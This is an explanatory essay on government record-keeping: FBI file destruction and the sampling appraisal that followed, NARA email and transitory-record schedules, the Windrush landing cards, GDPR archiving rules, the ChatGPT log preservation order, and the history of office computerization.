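The FBI began destroying files on a large scale in the mid-1970s, just after Congress had strengthened the public's right to request them. An unnamed agent told the *Wall Street Journal* that the bureau was destroying files because "they had to cough them up". The bureau's former records chief denied this and said the bureau was running out of space. An Archives official testified that the bureau had destroyed about 710,000 cubic feet of field office files in two years. That figure is hard to believe, because only about 300,000 cubic feet remained and the bureau expected to destroy only about 40% of its holdings in all.

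In 1978 the Archives compared 76 field office files with their headquarters counterparts and again found the field files not worth keeping. But FBI staff had chosen the 76 files. The historian Harold Fruchtbaum, who compared both sets of files on the Rosenberg espionage case, found the field files richer on subjects such as civil rights and labour unions.

The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, sued in June 1979 with other campaign groups, historians and journalists. In January 1980 Judge Harold Greene stopped the destruction of FBI files. He did not believe archivists who testified that they could judge records without seeing any of them, and said such decisions could not be made "wholly by remote control". According to the American Historical Association, he required a new plan based on "inspection of FBI files by trained archivists and historians".

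Steinwall points out that the archivists had generally followed accepted practice. She blames a tradition of putting the government's needs before the public's, which she traces partly to Schellenberg. Her explanation seems fair, although Schellenberg's categories would have worked much better if someone had read the files.

The case is more damaging to Jenkinson's rule, which depends on disinterested officials. Greene found that the public's new right of access had made the bureau's record keepers favour destruction. Agents had also sought permission for illegal break-ins in memos marked "Do Not File", which were kept out of the permanent files. Critics learned of the procedure because a 1966 memo explaining it survived.

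### Sampling 25 million files

The Archives assigned 17 people to the court-ordered appraisal, about as many as it normally used for the whole federal government. The FBI had roughly 25 million case files in 214 classes, most of which covered a type of offence, such as kidnapping or bank robbery.

At headquarters, the team aimed to read about one file in 2,000, but took at least 35 from every class with 1,500 files or more. It chose a random starting point in each class and took files at regular intervals. The FBI saw each list only on the morning the team collected the files, so nobody could remove anything in advance.

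A sample of 35 files can easily miss the valuable ones in a class if they are rare. If 10% of the files are valuable, the chance of finding none is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. If only 5% are valuable, it is 0.95³⁵, or about 17%. The team therefore also compiled a list of several thousand exceptional cases to keep, with suggestions from historians and journalists.

The team read nearly 18,000 files from headquarters, seven field offices and two offices abroad. In the main sample, it rated 0.9% of files as having high research potential, 4.8% medium, about 21% low and the other 73% none. Two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick, and thickness was the best single predictor of value.

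Earlier destruction of field office files weakened the test of the lawsuit's main issue. The team listed 968 headquarters files that should have had a counterpart in the field offices it visited, but found fewer than 200 of them. Sixty per cent of the surviving pairs received the same rating, and where the ratings differed, the headquarters file scored higher slightly more often. This supports the archivists' view of the average file. But field offices held more interview notes and surveillance logs, the raw material behind the reports, so the plaintiffs had the better argument about evidence of how agents worked.

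The final plan kept nearly everything in some classes, along with the exceptional cases and the thick files from headquarters. In classes with little research value, archivists would keep a small sample to document how the bureau carried out its investigations:

| Files in the class | Files kept |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | All |
| 21 to 400 | 21 |
| 401 to 10,000 | 5% |
| More than 10,000 | 500 |

Classes with more useful information about people and events got larger samples of 1,500 to 5,000 files. In total, the plan kept about 50,000 cubic feet of records. NARA later called the project the most elaborate and expensive appraisal in its history. Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986.

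### What historians can do with a sample

A regular sample with a random start lets historians estimate how often something happened. Suppose a class has 20,000 files on stolen cars, and archivists keep 500. If agents used an informant in 60 of the 500, the best estimate for the whole class is 12%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A collection of famous cases could not support such an estimate, because nobody would know how typical they were.

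The sample also partly answers Jenkinson's objection, because archivists draw the files at random instead of choosing them by taste. But they have to mark which files belong to the sample. If they mixed those files with the thick files and exceptional cases, the bureau's work would look more dramatic than it was.

The appraisal itself produced a baseline that no one could have calculated from the famous cases. The team noted that 3,045 files in the main sample, or 19%, involved a possible violation of someone's rights. Its broad definition covered arrests and derogatory information as well as wiretaps, so the figure is not a rate of proven abuse.

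The sample is far less useful to someone looking for a particular file. The file on a grandfather's stolen car, for example, has a 1 in 40 chance of having survived.

### Transitory and intermediary records

Most agencies have similar payroll, travel and office records. NARA covers these with General Records Schedules, so each agency doesn't have to write its own rules.

NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers the records that offices can destroy soonest. Transitory records are needed for only a short time, generally less than 180 days, and offices can destroy them when that need ends. Intermediary records exist only to create another record, and offices can destroy them once the final version exists and the earlier one is no longer needed. Neither class may include records needed to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". The US Department of Energy's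 copy, *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), still used the 2023 version when the department updated it in August 2026.

NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) says that, under the exception for decision-making, offices cannot use the schedule to destroy a draft if its comments show how a decision was made and the final version leaves out those comments.

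However, the same guidance gives task lists and assignments as possible examples of transitory records, and rough calculations and printouts used to verify data as examples of intermediary records. A single task list is trivial, but several years of them could show how many people handled claims and who did what. Marked printouts may be the only sign that somebody checked the figures. Staff can follow the rule in good faith and still destroy these records, because they are unlikely to regard them as evidence of decision-making.

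### Whose email survives

Sorting email by content is laborious because someone has to judge every message. Under NARA's Capstone approach, an agency instead sorts accounts by their owners' positions. NARA's *The Capstone Approach and Capstone GRS* (2015) argues that this is simpler, easier to automate and likely to bring more valuable email into the archives.

In 2023 NARA extended the rules for email to other electronic messages, such as texts and chats. Senior officials' messages are permanent records. Nextgov's *New Records Rules Require Agencies to Save Chats and Texts* (2023) reports that agencies must keep other officials' messages for at least seven years, and those of support and administrative staff without supervisory duties for at least three.

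Capstone is probably better than relying on busy staff to file their own email, and it makes it harder for a senior official to discard an embarrassing message by calling it routine. Agencies still remove some material from senior accounts before transfer, and NARA expects them to use documented criteria. NARA also lets agencies add lower-level staff to the permanent group if their positions mainly create permanent records about important functions or policy, or have historical significance, though a clerk who handles ordinary claims would rarely qualify.

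### What remains of an ordinary case

The next table applies these rules to the benefits office. The rules for the manual and the claim file are invented.

| Record | Rule | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Director's email about refusal rates | Capstone, permanent | Kept |
| Manual of eligibility rules | Office's own schedule, permanent | Kept |
| Claim file and decision letter | Office's own schedule, seven years | Destroyed |
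| Deciding official's email | Capstone, seven years | Probably destroyed |
| Clerk's email | Capstone, three years | Probably destroyed |
| Paper form typed into the database | Intermediary | Destroyed |
| List assigning claims to staff | Transitory | Destroyed |

A historian could learn what the director wanted and what the manual required, but not whether officials read each file before they signed the letter.

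FBI headquarters kept a policy file for each class of case, and the team appraising the bureau's records judged all of these files worth keeping. In some classes, though, the files contained misleading information that the team could correct only from the bureau's operating manual and the case files. The National Archives and Records Service concluded that such policy files recorded policy and intent, but not necessarily practice.

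Steinwall cites the historian JoAnne Yates, who called the habit of keeping only the records of an organisation's top people a "tip-of-the-iceberg" approach. Sorting email by seniority seems likely to strengthen that habit. An agency can counter it by scheduling a sample of routine case files as permanent, as the FBI had to, but someone has to propose this before the files reach their destruction date.

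### The cost of keeping more

There is a reasonable case for destroying most records. By 1975 the FBI's headquarters files filled 7,000 six-drawer cabinets. In 1979 the acting Archivist, James O'Neill, defended the destruction by saying that the Archives could not collect "every bit of unique information" and had to look for a central core.

Finding and reviewing old records also costs money. In 1977 the bureau spent $2.8 million and assigned 282 agents to reduce its backlog of public requests, which fell from 7,566 to 4,910 in five months. That is more than $1,000 for each request removed from the backlog, although the agents must have answered more requests than the drop shows, since new ones kept arriving.

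Digital records take up less space than paper but need more upkeep. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last* reports that the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection in 2024. Archivists have to move files to new formats as old ones become obsolete, and a careless conversion can change the content. Someone must still remove sensitive material before the public can read the files, and some requesters wait more than a decade for a full response.

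The storage space and reviewing time that files require are a good reason not to keep them all, but only a weak reason not to keep a sample. A sample of 500 files out of 20,000 needs only 2.5% of the space, and roughly the same share of the reviewing time if the files are typical.

### Digital records in 2025 and 2026

NARA is still finding out how much digital material it will receive. In *2025 Federal Agency Records Management Reporting Period and Questionnaires*, Fischer (2026) asked agencies to list their permanent electronic records over 5 terabytes, except messages covered by Capstone, so that NARA could plan for them. Agencies had until 15 May 2026 to reply.

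Scheduling is changing too. NARA's *Memos to Agency Records Officers (AC Memos)* lists draft revisions to two general schedules, sent out for comment in March 2026, and a checklist for agencies undergoing reorganisation, issued in September 2025. Reorganisations put records at risk because the staff who know what a series contains may leave before anyone has described it. NARA also issued a memo on AI materials in 2026.

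A separate dispute concerns White House records, which come under their own law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978. In April 2026 the Justice Department argued that Congress had no power to pass the law. The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued, and in May a federal judge ordered White House staff to comply with it while the case continued. He has so far called the law "likely constitutional".

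Even a valid records law cannot recover a message that an app has already deleted. US cabinet officials have discussed military plans on Signal, an encrypted app that can be set to erase messages automatically. Agencies can capture messages from some encrypted apps, but only if they set up the accounts or devices for it before the conversation starts.

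## Privacy law and the destruction of records

Retention schedules let offices destroy routine files, and privacy law may require them to if the files concern living people. UK officials cited privacy law as their reason for destroying the landing cards of some of the "Windrush generation", the migrants who came to the UK from the Caribbean and other parts of the Commonwealth between 1948 and 1973.

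### What happened to the landing cards

The name comes from the *Empire Windrush*, a ship that brought hundreds of people to the UK in 1948, mainly from the Caribbean. Commonwealth citizens then had the right to live in the UK indefinitely. In 1973, an immigration law ended that right for newcomers but preserved it for those already settled. According to the National Audit Office's *Handling of the Windrush situation* (2018), the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, did not give those settled residents papers confirming their status and kept no record of who had it.

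That became a serious problem under the "hostile environment", a policy of making life in the UK difficult for illegal migrants. Laws passed in 2014 and 2016 tightened immigration checks on people who wanted to rent a home, keep a bank account or claim benefits. Some lawful residents who could not prove their status lost jobs or homes, and the Home Office detained or removed others. By the end of September 2018, a Home Office taskforce had given 2,658 people citizenship or permission to stay.

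A landing card, or "registry slip", showed when a person had arrived and where they had travelled from. Channel 4's *Who destroyed the Windrush landing cards* reports that the UK Border Agency, then part of the Home Office, approved the disposal of millions of paper records in June 2009 and destroyed the slips in October 2010. In The Conversation's *Windrush scandal*, a historian writes that it is hard not to connect the destruction with the hostile environment policy. A deliberate connection is unlikely, because the agency approved the disposal almost three years before the Home Secretary, Theresa May, announced the policy.

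The Home Office said it acted to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, which barred organisations from keeping personal data for longer than necessary. It also judged the slips to be "of limited value". In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it said that nobody had decided to destroy Windrush papers specifically, and that any such papers would have been destroyed when the wider collections that held them reached their disposal dates. These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that nobody considered what the slips might be needed for.

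The Act did not force the agency to destroy the cards. Boyd, Woollard and colleagues (2018) point out in *The destruction of the 'Windrush' disembarkation cards* that it had exemptions for research, and that official guidance accepted permanent preservation in an archive as a legitimate purpose. A code of practice endorsed by the regulator warned that "over-cautious interpretation" of the Act could lead people to destroy files that belonged in archives.

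The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued in *Windrush landing cards destruction* (2020) that destroying the cards may itself have broken the Act. The firm noted that organisations also had to hold data "adequate" for their purposes, and the Home Office was deciding people's immigration cases without evidence it had thrown away. The regulator had announced no investigation by then, so the argument remained untested.

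### Would the cards have helped?

The Home Office maintained that the slips gave no reliable evidence of continuing residence. This is partly right. Anyone claiming the preserved right had to show that they were settled in the UK on 1 January 1973, and the right could lapse after two years abroad. A slip from 1961 does not prove that a person was living in the UK in 1973 or has lived there since.

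Two barristers consulted by Channel 4 thought the department was understating the cards' value. Someone with school or tax records from later years might lack only proof of arrival, especially if they had come as a child on a parent's passport. One barrister estimated that the number of people whose status a card would materially change was "very low – but not zero".

A former Home Office employee quoted by The Independent said that once staff could no longer search the cards, they sent applicants a standard letter saying that the department could "find no trace of you in our files". Some recipients may have had a card until the department destroyed it.

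It seems that nobody knows how many landing cards there were. Boyd and colleagues describe them as recording about half a million migrants, but that figure seems to come from migration estimates, not a count of cards. The Home Office said in a written answer that the great majority of people from independent Commonwealth countries did not need a landing card before the 1971 Act took effect, and that officers completed only "a very small number". In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, one MP named three men whose entry the cards would have proved, while another doubted that early arrivals had filled in any. An inventory made before the cards were destroyed could have settled the question.

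The standard of proof probably mattered more than the landing cards. *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), the official inquiry into the scandal, reproduces a 2006 staff instruction that let caseworkers accept other persuasive evidence when applicants had no conclusive documents, such as having married and raised a family in the UK before 1973. Later, staff sometimes asked for a document, or in some cases more than one, for every year of residence, often more than 40 years. Applicants would rarely have needed a landing card under the 2006 instruction, and a card would rarely have been enough under the later practice.

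Both official reviews trace the problem to 1973. Williams writes that the failure to issue documents or keep records "set the trap for the Windrush generation". On this view, the failure to make a list in the first place did the most damage. Some substitutes for the cards exist, and The National's *Windrush row* reports that arrival records in the UK National Archives could help people prove their case.

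Missing records can also hide how many people were harmed. The Home Office reviewed 11,800 cases of detention or removal and found 164 in which the record suggested that the person might have been in the UK before 1973. It considered that it had most likely acted wrongly in 18 of these. The 164 would not include anyone who had arrived before 1973 but whose file held no sign of it.

### What European law requires and permits

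The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, replaced the directive that the UK's 1998 Act had implemented. It covers information about living people who can be identified. For example, a benefits office might keep a log that records, for each claim, the claimant's name, the AI system's recommendation, the official who signed the letter and how long that official spent on the file. The regulation would protect the official as well as the claimant.

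Data minimisation means an organisation may hold only the personal data its purpose requires. Researchers checking whether officials still read the files need the times and decisions but not the claimants' names. Storage limitation means the organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The right to erasure lets people demand deletion in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or they withdraw the consent it relied on.

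The regulation relaxes these rules for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, and for statistics. Organisations may store personal data for longer if they use it only for these purposes. They can also refuse a request for erasure if erasing the data would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Organisations must do the work without identifying anyone if that is possible.

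Who can use each exception depends on the organisation:

| Purpose | Public archive with a legal duty to keep records | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving in the public interest | Yes | Usually not, because it has no such duty |
| Scientific or historical research | Yes | Yes, for genuine research with safeguards |
| Statistics | Yes | Yes, if the results are aggregates and nobody uses them to make decisions about individuals |

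A national archive could therefore keep the benefits office's log for future historians, even if their research topics are not yet known. A private insurer would find it much harder to justify keeping an identical log. It could run a research project on the log, but the possibility that somebody might want the data in fifty years is a weak basis for keeping names. The insurer might give the log to a public archive, though it would need a legal basis for the transfer.

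Boyd and colleagues expected the GDPR to cause unnecessary destruction of records despite these exceptions. The regulation requires organisations to catalogue their personal data and set time limits for keeping it, and the administrators who set those limits may not recognise the research value of old files. Boyd and colleagues want organisations to keep anything of potential historical interest by default, with periodic reviews. They also suggest announcing planned destruction in advance so that others can object, much as the US already does for some federal records.

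In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft defines scientific research broadly enough to include work that also serves a commercial interest, and it would make data easier to reuse for research, archiving or statistics. Data would no longer count as personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the people concerned. These changes would help private firms more than public archives, which can already use the archiving exception. The draft has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and they may amend it first, so archives should plan around the current law.

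### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can require an organisation to keep data that it has promised to delete. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. The publishers argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a preservation order at a hearing in January 2025, but asked why OpenAI could not separate the deleted chats and anonymise them.

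In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for 'AI privilege' as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the order covered the free service and most individual subscriptions, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. It did not cover ChatGPT's business and university versions, or software customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI protested that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. It kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

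The publishers worried that deletions would make the surviving logs a biased sample. If users deleted a tenth of their ordinary chats but half of those that reproduced a newspaper article, the chats reproducing articles would be only about 56% as common among the surviving logs as they were originally (0.5 / 0.9). Collecting more surviving logs would not correct this. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a law firm's account, the court was concerned about this kind of bias and thought it too early to decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate.

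In August Wang approved a plan to sample some of the chats marked for deletion. The parties then negotiated an end to the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended the general duty to save new deletions as of 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts.

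The two sides also disagreed about how many logs the publishers should see. The Decoder reports that OpenAI offered 20 million, citing a computer scientist who considered that number statistically valid. The *Times* wanted 120 million, partly to show trends over time. Both positions make some sense. As a hypothetical example, if one chat in 10,000 reproduced an article and the logs covered 24 months, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 such chats, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 4%. A single month would contain only about 83, giving a margin of error of about 21%. With 120 million logs, the monthly margin would fall to about 9%.

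Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She had not yet decided whether to impose sanctions.

The court order preserved a large record of how people used ChatGPT in mid-2025, but that record is a poor historical baseline. It leaves out most business users and, since the October agreement, Europeans. It was also preserved for a lawsuit, so OpenAI may be free to delete the logs when the case ends. Users had often been told that deletion would be permanent, so preserving their chats may make future promises of deletion harder to believe.

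### Why destruction can be the right choice

People can misuse a register in ways its makers never intended. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded each person's religion in detailed population registers. During the occupation, German authorities and Dutch officials used these registers to help find Jews for deportation, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered. In 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry to make its records harder to use. Historians also give other reasons for the high death toll, but registers that omitted religion would have been much less useful to the occupiers.

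In an emergency, a later legislature may weaken the law that keeps an archive's files sealed. US law protected the answers people gave to the 1940 census, but Congress loosened that protection in 1942. The Census Bureau had already supplied tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. In 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC.

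Old data can also do harm because they are wrong. When the Home Office believed that someone should not be in the UK, it placed them in a "migration refusal pool" and shared the list with other public bodies, which could then impose sanctions. The National Audit Office and a government inspectorate had repeatedly raised concerns about the data since 2014, but the department declined a recommendation to clean up its database. It was therefore using poor records against people whom landing cards might have helped. Stored data can also be hacked, and OpenAI warned that keeping deleted chats would increase the risk of a breach.

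These examples are a strong reason to destroy, or never collect, details that an office doesn't need, particularly religion, ethnicity and political views. The case is weaker for records that people may need to prove their rights, such as the landing cards. Boyd and colleagues describe the risk to people from archiving as low. That is reasonable for a well-run archive in a stable democracy, but a file may be kept for a century, and the archive or the government could change in that time.

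### Keeping part of the record

Replacing names with codes is often the cheapest way to protect privacy. An archive can give each official in a benefits office a code and store the list of names and codes separately. Researchers could still see whether one official signed forty letters an hour. In a small office, though, colleagues could probably guess which code belonged to whom.

If the archive destroys the list of names, researchers can no longer link the records to other records. Under the protocol for a British cancer survey, *Collection of cancer Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMS)*, the team will destroy identifying details when the study ends and keep the rest for ten years. This protects the patients, but nobody could trace them decades later. Boyd and colleagues list several studies that depended on such tracing. In one, researchers used names from a 1937–1939 British survey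 of family diets to find links between childhood diet and cancer. The landing cards might have supported a similar study of how Caribbean migrants fared in old age.

Keeping only a sample of files protects everyone whose file is not chosen, but the sample may contain too few unusual cases. The Home Office's quality checks had this weakness. Staff checked a random 2% of decisions, and only about 5.6% of settlement and citizenship decisions were refusals. For every 10,000 of these decisions, the sample would include only about 11 of roughly 560 refusals. An archive could instead keep 2% of approvals and 20% of refusals, as long as it recorded both rates so that researchers could correct for the difference.

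Aggregate tables protect people better still, provided that no cell describes only one or two of them. However, they include only what their compilers thought to count. A yearly table might show that officials signed all 1,000 refusals, but if the compiler didn't count the minutes spent on each file, nobody can later work out how many files the officials had read. Nor can anyone recalculate an old table when a definition changes.

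A sealed collection keeps more detail because only approved people can use it, under supervision. For *Ethnic minority GP trainees at risk for underperformance assessments*, a Dutch study of doctors in training, the national statistics office removed identifying details and kept the data in a secure system. The team could analyse the data there but could not export them. Such rules can make it hard for outsiders to check the work. The office also planned to keep the data for only ten years, while the biologists who resurveyed Yosemite needed records about ninety years old.

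The US opens the named records of each census after 72 years. The Census Bureau and the National Archives agreed on this rule in 1952, and Congress wrote it into law in 1978. The 1950 census opened in April 2022. By then most of the adults in it had died, so publication could do them little harm. The delay is a serious problem for anyone trying to detect a change while people can still reverse it, because a file sealed for 72 years in 2026 would open in 2098. Publishing statistics from the sealed records before they open, as the Census Bureau does, reduces the problem.

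Australia's government used to destroy the named census forms after extracting the statistics. Since 2001, people have been able to let the National Archives of Australia keep their named answers, sealed for 99 years. Only a little over half agreed in 2001, so the records opened in 2100 will lack many families.

People who refuse consent may differ from those who give it. *The potential for linking cohort participants to official criminal records* warns that relying on consent may systematically leave out some groups and bias the findings. An opt-in record of decision-making could have the same problem if the officials who signed without reading were the least willing to take part. Australia's historians will at least be able to compare the named records with the full census statistics. If the collection has too few young men or city dwellers, they can give more weight to the records of those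 in these groups who agreed, but they cannot correct for differences that the census did not measure.

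## Reconstructing how government offices were computerized

Governments and large companies began giving clerical work to electronic computers in the 1950s, which is probably the nearest precedent for handing decision roles to AI systems. Few people who ran those offices before computers are still alive to interview, so historians depend on records written at the time. The surviving records cover staff numbers and machine costs well, but contain much less about who decided the cases.

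### Counting jobs at the tax service

Around 1960, many Americans worried that automation would put people out of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implications of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1963) is a reading list of 307 entries, most of them from a period of about two years. It supplements an earlier list of more than 500. One article on the 1963 list predicted that eight to ten million people would be unemployed by the end of the decade.

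The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own studies concentrated on what happened to staff. *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963) examines the first stages of the changeover at the IRS, the US tax agency. According to the bureau, this 74-page case study covers how the IRS planned, staffed and trained for the change, and how the change affected employees and occupations.

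The changeover produced the IRS's first consolidated records of taxpayers' accounts. *Modernizing America's Tax Agency* describes them as a set of very large tape files, called the Master File, which the IRS could update only once a week, in a process that took three days.

A study of the first stages of computerization could not show where it would lead. Some years later, the General Accounting Office's *IRS Can Better Plan for and Control Its ADP Resources* found that the IRS had assigned nearly 29,000 of its 86,000 employees to automatic data processing, which accounted for almost a quarter of the agency's operating costs.

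The study's subject also limits its use as a baseline. Its listed topics all concern the workforce, and even a complete account of jobs and training could leave out who decided whether to query a tax return. The bureau knew that some people also worried about how decisions would be made. Its reading list includes a 1962 pamphlet, *Cybernation*, which warned that computerized decision-making would give too little consideration to the individual. But the public argument was about unemployment, so the statisticians counted jobs.

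### Twenty private offices

Three years earlier, the bureau had published a companion study of private industry. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) covered 20 offices that had installed large computers between 1954 and 1956. Each system cost over $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. The offices represented more than half of the companies then using such machines for large-scale clerical work. The bureau's staff interviewed managers and union officials and compiled figures from personnel records.

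About 2,800 people worked in the units whose tasks the computers took over. Most of them posted or checked records, filed, did calculations or ran punched-card machines. Within a year, about a third had moved to other positions, and nearly a sixth had resigned, retired, died or gone on leave. The offices had laid off nine people, and most of the others were still in the same position.

Those nine layoffs account for little more than 1% of the reduction in the affected units, where employment fell by about 25%, or roughly 700 jobs. The rest came from transfers and from people who left without being replaced. Layoff figures alone would therefore make the computers' effect on these units look very small, and headcounts alone could give the impression that 700 people were put out of work.

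The effect on whole offices is harder to judge. Total employment at 17 of them grew by an average of 7% between 1953 and 1957, while clerical employment across the country grew by 15%. Six of the 17 grew faster than the national rate. In an office of 4,000, about the average size, growing by 7% instead of 15% means 320 fewer jobs. The affected units made up only about 5% of office staff, or 200 people, and a quarter of 200 is 50. Most of the gap must therefore have some cause other than the computers, unless managers elsewhere in the office were also holding back on hiring because they expected the computer.

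Only 52 of the 915 employees who programmed, ran or managed the computers came from the affected units. The offices filled over 80% of the new positions from their own staff, but they typically chose men aged 25 to 34 with some college education and a background in accounting or similar work, and few women or older workers. The personnel records show that "no layoffs" and "new opportunities" were both true, but largely for different people.

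### Which office counts as "before"?

Only one of the 20 computers Weinberg describes replaced a more or less manual system. The other offices had processed their data for years with punched-card equipment, and Weinberg calls the computer "the latest step in a sequence". The "before" figures therefore describe an office that already did much of its arithmetic and sorting by machine. Older records would be needed to show how clerks worked before punched cards.

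A "before" count made on the day the computer was delivered would miss any jobs that had already gone. Introducing a computer took nearly three years on average, from the first feasibility study to normal operation, and most offices cut back on filling vacancies well before the machine arrived.

Some offices ran the old and new methods side by side for several months so that work could continue if the computer failed. This gave them the kind of overlap climatologists want when a station changes its thermometer. An office could have recorded every case in which the clerks and the computer reached different results, and how it settled them. But managers had little reason to save the comparison once the computer was reliable.

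The offices reported how much faster the work became. One insurer had needed four days to process 141,000 premium bills but processed 200,000 in two days with the computer, which cut the elapsed time per bill by about 65%. These figures do not measure how long anyone spent looking at a bill, before or after the change. Weinberg warns that no measure existed for an office's overall productivity, and the study did not collect employees' or supervisors' views of the changes.

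Other researchers chose different designs. For a later study of insurance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent two mail surveys to over 400 companies, which employed nearly 90% of the industry's workers. *Observations on the Dynamics of a Change to Electronic Data-Processing Equipment*, a 1960 case study, followed one power company through a five-year changeover that affected more than 1,600 employees. Mail surveys can establish how far computers had spread, but finding out how a supervisor's job had changed probably required a researcher to spend time on site.

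### What a staff grade can hide

In Britain, the Treasury controlled staffing across the civil service, so its files contain many arguments about who should run the machines and what those staff should be paid. Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* (2003) uses such files to trace the officials who promoted office machinery from the interwar years onwards. The book also covers the nineteenth century, when reformers divided government work into "intellectual" work for an elite and "mechanical" work for everyone else, so departments had been describing clerks' work as mechanical long before they bought computers.

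Job grades make the official record misleading. Mar Hicks found in *Programmed Inequality* (2017) that women did much of the skilled work on early government computers, including programming, in grades that officials classed as routine. In 1959, one woman who programmed and tested new computers also had to train two men with no computing experience. The men then became managers, and she became an assistant below them. A staff list would show two managers and an assistant, and a reader would naturally assume that the managers were the ones who understood the machines.

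Official accounts of equal pay also concealed this. The government phased in equal pay for women in the civil service between 1955 and 1961, but it excluded the machine operators' grades on the grounds that they employed too few men to set a male rate for women to match. A summary saying the civil service had equal pay by 1961 would therefore be wrong about many of the women who worked with computers.

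One woman's career cannot show how common such treatment was, but Hicks's findings are a good reason to distrust any reconstruction that relies on grades alone. Historians also need letters or machine-room records that describe the work particular people did.

### From the grants officer to the system designer

The history of the Dutch government's student grants shows more directly how decisions moved from officials to computers. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) divides that history into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens in person and have real freedom to decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that has taken over much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and officials see only the exceptions.

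Until the mid-1960s, grants officers judged whether each student was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. Officials decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a student who had arrived by car. The main restraint was that a superior had to sign each decision.

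| Period | Who decided an ordinary application |
|---|---|
| Before the mid-1960s | A grants officer, with a superior's signature |
| Early 1980s | The computer proposed a decision, and an officer accepted or rejected it |
| From 1986 | The computer, after clerks had typed in the student's form |
| From about 1996 | The computer, increasingly using data that students entered themselves |

The change between the first two rows happened gradually. At first the computer only stored information and printed the officer's decision. But printed decisions needed standard categories, which in turn needed standard information, so automating one step led the agency to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s officers were still formally responsible for every decision, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's answer. A 1986 law set out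 the assessment in great detail, and the agency replaced its grants officers with form processors. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Traffic fines changed much faster. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning. If the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor could lower it or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the government moved these offences out of criminal law and introduced a central computer system. Cameras came to record most speeding offences, police staff entered the data, and a new collection agency sent out fixed fines without anyone judging the case. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have paid less, but the new law did not allow this reduction. A prosecutor looked at a case only if the driver appealed.

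Bovens and Zouridis argue that in both cases discretion passed to the people who turned the law into software, because they had to decide what vague terms meant and how to link one agency's data to another's. Their best evidence is a dispute over travel expenses, in which the administrative court rejected an interpretation of the rules that the designers had built into the student finance system. The designers had evidently done more than copy out the law. Their choices could also affect more students than any grants officer's. An officer who handles 500 applications a year and misreads a rule gets at most 500 wrong, whereas a designer who misreads it can affect every student in the country.

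For traffic fines, much of the discretion must have moved to the legislators who set the amounts. Some presumably also lies with whoever chooses where to put the cameras.

This account is persuasive about the direction of change but weaker on how complete it was. Like a fisher's memory of an exceptional day, the stories about the car and the sewing show what officials could do, but not how often they did it. For the later stages, Bovens and Zouridis write that the computer handled the "overwhelming majority" of traffic cases and that appeals were rare, but they give no figures and refer readers to Zouridis's 2000 book, in Dutch, for details. They also limit their claims to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

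Students may well have been better off in some respects, since a computer cannot see who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research from 2000 that found better legal quality when an expert system fully supported the decision. Most of the errors in that research arose where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Partial support, with an official still signing the decision, may therefore be the riskiest arrangement.

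Politicians approved the new laws and paid for the computers along the way, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they never explicitly debated whether the overall change was desirable.

### The records that last

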